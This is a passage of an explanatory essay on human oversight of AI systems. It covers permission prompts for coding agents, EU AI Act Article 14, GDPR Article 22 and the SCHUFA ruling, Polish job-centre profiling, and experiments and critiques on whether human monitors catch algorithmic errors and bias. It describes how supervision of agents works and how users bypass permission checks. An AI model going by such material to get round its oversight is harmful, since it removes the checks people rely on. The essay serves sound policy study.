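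Watching causes the shortest delay, but it occupies the supervisor for the whole 20 minutes. With risk-based approval she can do other work between prompts, though the agent will wait longer if she doesn't notice one. If she reverses every mistake she notices late, watching leaves 2.0 mistakes that do lasting damage, slightly fewer than risk-based approval. Noticing a mistake late doesn't help with payments, messages or permanent deletions.

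Four mistakes in 100 actions is a lot. If the agent made a tenth as many, and the supervisor were just as good at catching them, approving every action would take 1,250 prompts, or over five hours of her time, for each mistake stopped. Approving only risky actions would take about 110 prompts, or 28 minutes. In practice, she would probably become less attentive as mistakes became rarer.

People can usually turn these checks off, so the trade-off between adoption and accuracy applies to the supervision as well as to the agent. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If a quarter of users in the invented task turned off the checks because of the 100 prompts, the average number of mistakes that take effect would rise from 3.2 to 3.4. A less demanding check can therefore protect more people, even if it catches fewer mistakes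 each time someone uses it.

Reversible actions reduce the damage under all three kinds of supervision. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clear whether the user can undo an action. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. A user who refuses to let an agent delete one folder may not want it to delete any others, and the agent should not have to ask about each one.

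## European law on the power to override

People who use a coding agent can usually turn off its permission prompts, but EU law makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Two EU laws affect the human monitor's role. The AI Act requires companies to design these systems so that someone can oversee them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the people a decision affects.

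### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that supplies the system (the provider) must build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The left column below summarises what a monitor must be able to do, according to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text. The examples are invented.

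| What the monitor must be able to do | Example with hiring software |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | She knows that it handles foreign qualifications badly, and notices if all scores drop overnight |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Her training covers how easily recruiters accept a ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
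| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She interviews someone whom the software ranked near the bottom |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She halts it before it sends out rejections |

The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't generally oblige a monitor to check every output, and it sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each independently missed 30% of false matches, both would miss only 9%, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

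Strict shortlists and caps on adjustments did well in some experiments, but they may be hard to reconcile with Article 14, under which monitors should be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". A provider might argue that a strict limit is proportionate, or might add an off switch.

The monitor's awareness of automation bias depends on the deployer as well as the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for this bias as asymmetrically divided between the two. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases the monitor must handle in an hour.

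None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment among the listed areas. The Commission's marked-up copy of the AI Act shows no Omnibus changes to Article 14.

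The delay gives regulators time to make the requirements more specific. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) write in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that Article 14 still needs to be turned into concrete practices. They hope the report will inform future standards and guidelines.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

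Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This covers, for example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. When the decision relies on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

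The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Wilson and colleagues think it likely that the vast majority of AI systems in use are not solely automated, which leaves the people affected by those systems without the GDPR's protections against automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

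OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to National Law Review, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that lenders refused almost everyone whose score was too low. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore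 comply with Article 22.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by pointing to an employee who could have ignored the score but hardly ever did. However, heavy reliance on a score doesn't prove that staff gave it no thought. A careful lender might refuse nearly every low-scoring applicant because low scores predict unpaid loans. Lenders could also encourage staff to override scores more often to look less dependent on them, which might make decisions worse, as most bail judges' overrides did. The case involved a score that one company sold to another, so it does not directly settle cases where an employer's staff follow its own software.

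Article 22 may change. A Commission proposal would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited except in limited cases. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to the proposal. *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states left the change out of a draft compromise.

### Polish job centres and the unused override

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide what help unemployed people could apply for, as GISWatch reports. It assigned each person to one of three profiles using 24 pieces of information. Eight came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about 30% of people were in the third profile, for those with the most serious difficulties, and job centres offered them little in practice.

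Counsellors could change a profile if they typed a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of them had used the option at least once. These figures are compatible because there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, so a counsellor who profiled all of them once would have changed one or two profiles at that rate.

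Counsellors had little time to question the result. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each required question. Writing a justification took even more time, and the ministry could inspect it. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

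In Almog's experiment, freelancers accepted less AI advice when an evaluator could see that they had switched to it. The Polish software made it visible when people rejected its result, and they rarely rejected it. Perhaps people avoid whichever choice leaves a record. Forecasting researchers recommend asking planners to explain their changes to discourage needless ones. In Poland that requirement probably discouraged useful changes too, but nobody knows how many, because the figures don't show how many profiles were wrong.

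The 0.58% also understates the counsellors' influence, because they controlled much of the information that went into the score. One question was why the person found it difficult to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness. For a homeless person, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what she thought the real problem was. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their answers. Counsellors could therefore change the result without using the override, and the ministry's count would not include these cases.

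Unemployed people could not appeal against their profile. The pressure to abandon the system came mainly from outside the job centres. Campaigners went to court to get the scoring rules published. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then decided to abolish the system.

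### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Monitors may often override an algorithm's advice and still let its bias through. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

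The researchers gave 460 of the professionals no AI, 474 a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to choose women over men and favoured Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce the preference for Germans. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

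The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by following the AI every time. Their preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one, so they added their biases to the AI's instead of correcting the AI.

Warning the professionals about the generic AI gave them the kind of knowledge of a system's limits that Article 14 requires, but it was not enough. The test was hard, though, because they were paid for picking productive or trustworthy applicants, not for avoiding discrimination. An overseer with training and explicit instructions to look for bias might do better. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

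EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's policy team, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It compared people advised by a biased AI with people who had no AI, and did not measure how much the AI would discriminate if it decided alone. The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, so their choices probably favoured men less than the AI's would have.

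Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the final decisions for bias, giving decision-makers data on their own biases, and writing guidelines on when to override. Their longer report also recommends letting users justify their overrides. The Polish experience suggests that an organisation should make it quick to justify an override, and should not let staff think it will hold overrides against them.

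### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that governments rely on human oversight for protection it can't provide. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies let public agencies use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
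3. Evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. Agencies can therefore meet the condition while harmful errors continue.
5. Meeting it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and lets the agency and its supplier shift blame to the overseer.

Wilson and colleagues quote Green's complaint that reliance on human oversight rests on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

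The evidence for the third step is mixed. The Zurich monitors made forecasts slightly worse, and most bail judges did worse than their algorithm. But hotline workers in Allegheny seem to have caught some faulty scores, and the Colorado teams' discretion apparently did no harm. Green needs only the weaker claim that oversight often fails, because a legal safeguard that works in only some offices leaves people in the others unprotected.

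The fifth step is about how agencies behave, so experiments on individual monitors can't establish it. The Polish case supports it only in part. Officials there did describe the algorithm as advisory, but according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska they justified it mainly as objective and scientific, unlike the subjective judgment of staff. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, is a clearer example. Wilson and colleagues report that it excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim that a human played a role in theirs.

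Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Under this proposal, the Polish ministry might have had to test whether counsellors with five minutes per interview could spot a wrong profile. The audit and the court ruling came only after the system had been in use for years.

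Monitors may be more attentive during a short trial before deployment than after a year on the job, so the agency would need to repeat the test. Public reviewers could also approve a popular system that treats a minority badly.

### Reasons for oversight besides accuracy

Human oversight might be worth having even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. One argument is that dignity entitles someone who loses a benefit or a job to the attention of a person who can understand her situation, and that a more accurate score can't replace that attention. But a formal power to override doesn't guarantee any attention. The Polish ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the people they interviewed, some of whom never learned that they had a profile.

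Accountability is another reason. If an official signs a decision, the person affected knows who has to answer for it. Green would reply that the official may be the wrong person to blame if she had no time to check the output and no say in buying the software. An agency could meet this objection by holding both the official and the managers who chose the system responsible for its results.

The argument from contestability is that people should be able to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises work on human oversight for concentrating on the operator. Ji asks whether the person affected has the chance to understand, question and reshape the decision. An appeal gives that person the chance, and may bring in facts that the algorithm lacked.

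Appeals also make the reviewer's job easier, because the decisions she checks are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. If half of those 200 appeal, along with 2% of the others, the reviewer gets 296 appeals, and about a third of them concern real mistakes. If she checked every refusal, only one in 50 would be a mistake, and she would find it harder to stay attentive.

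The other 100 people with wrong refusals never appeal. They may be the least able to, since Ji notes that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides and less knowledge of how institutions work. The agency could look for such mistakes by checking a random sample of uncontested refusals, but a sample of 500 would include only about five wrong ones.
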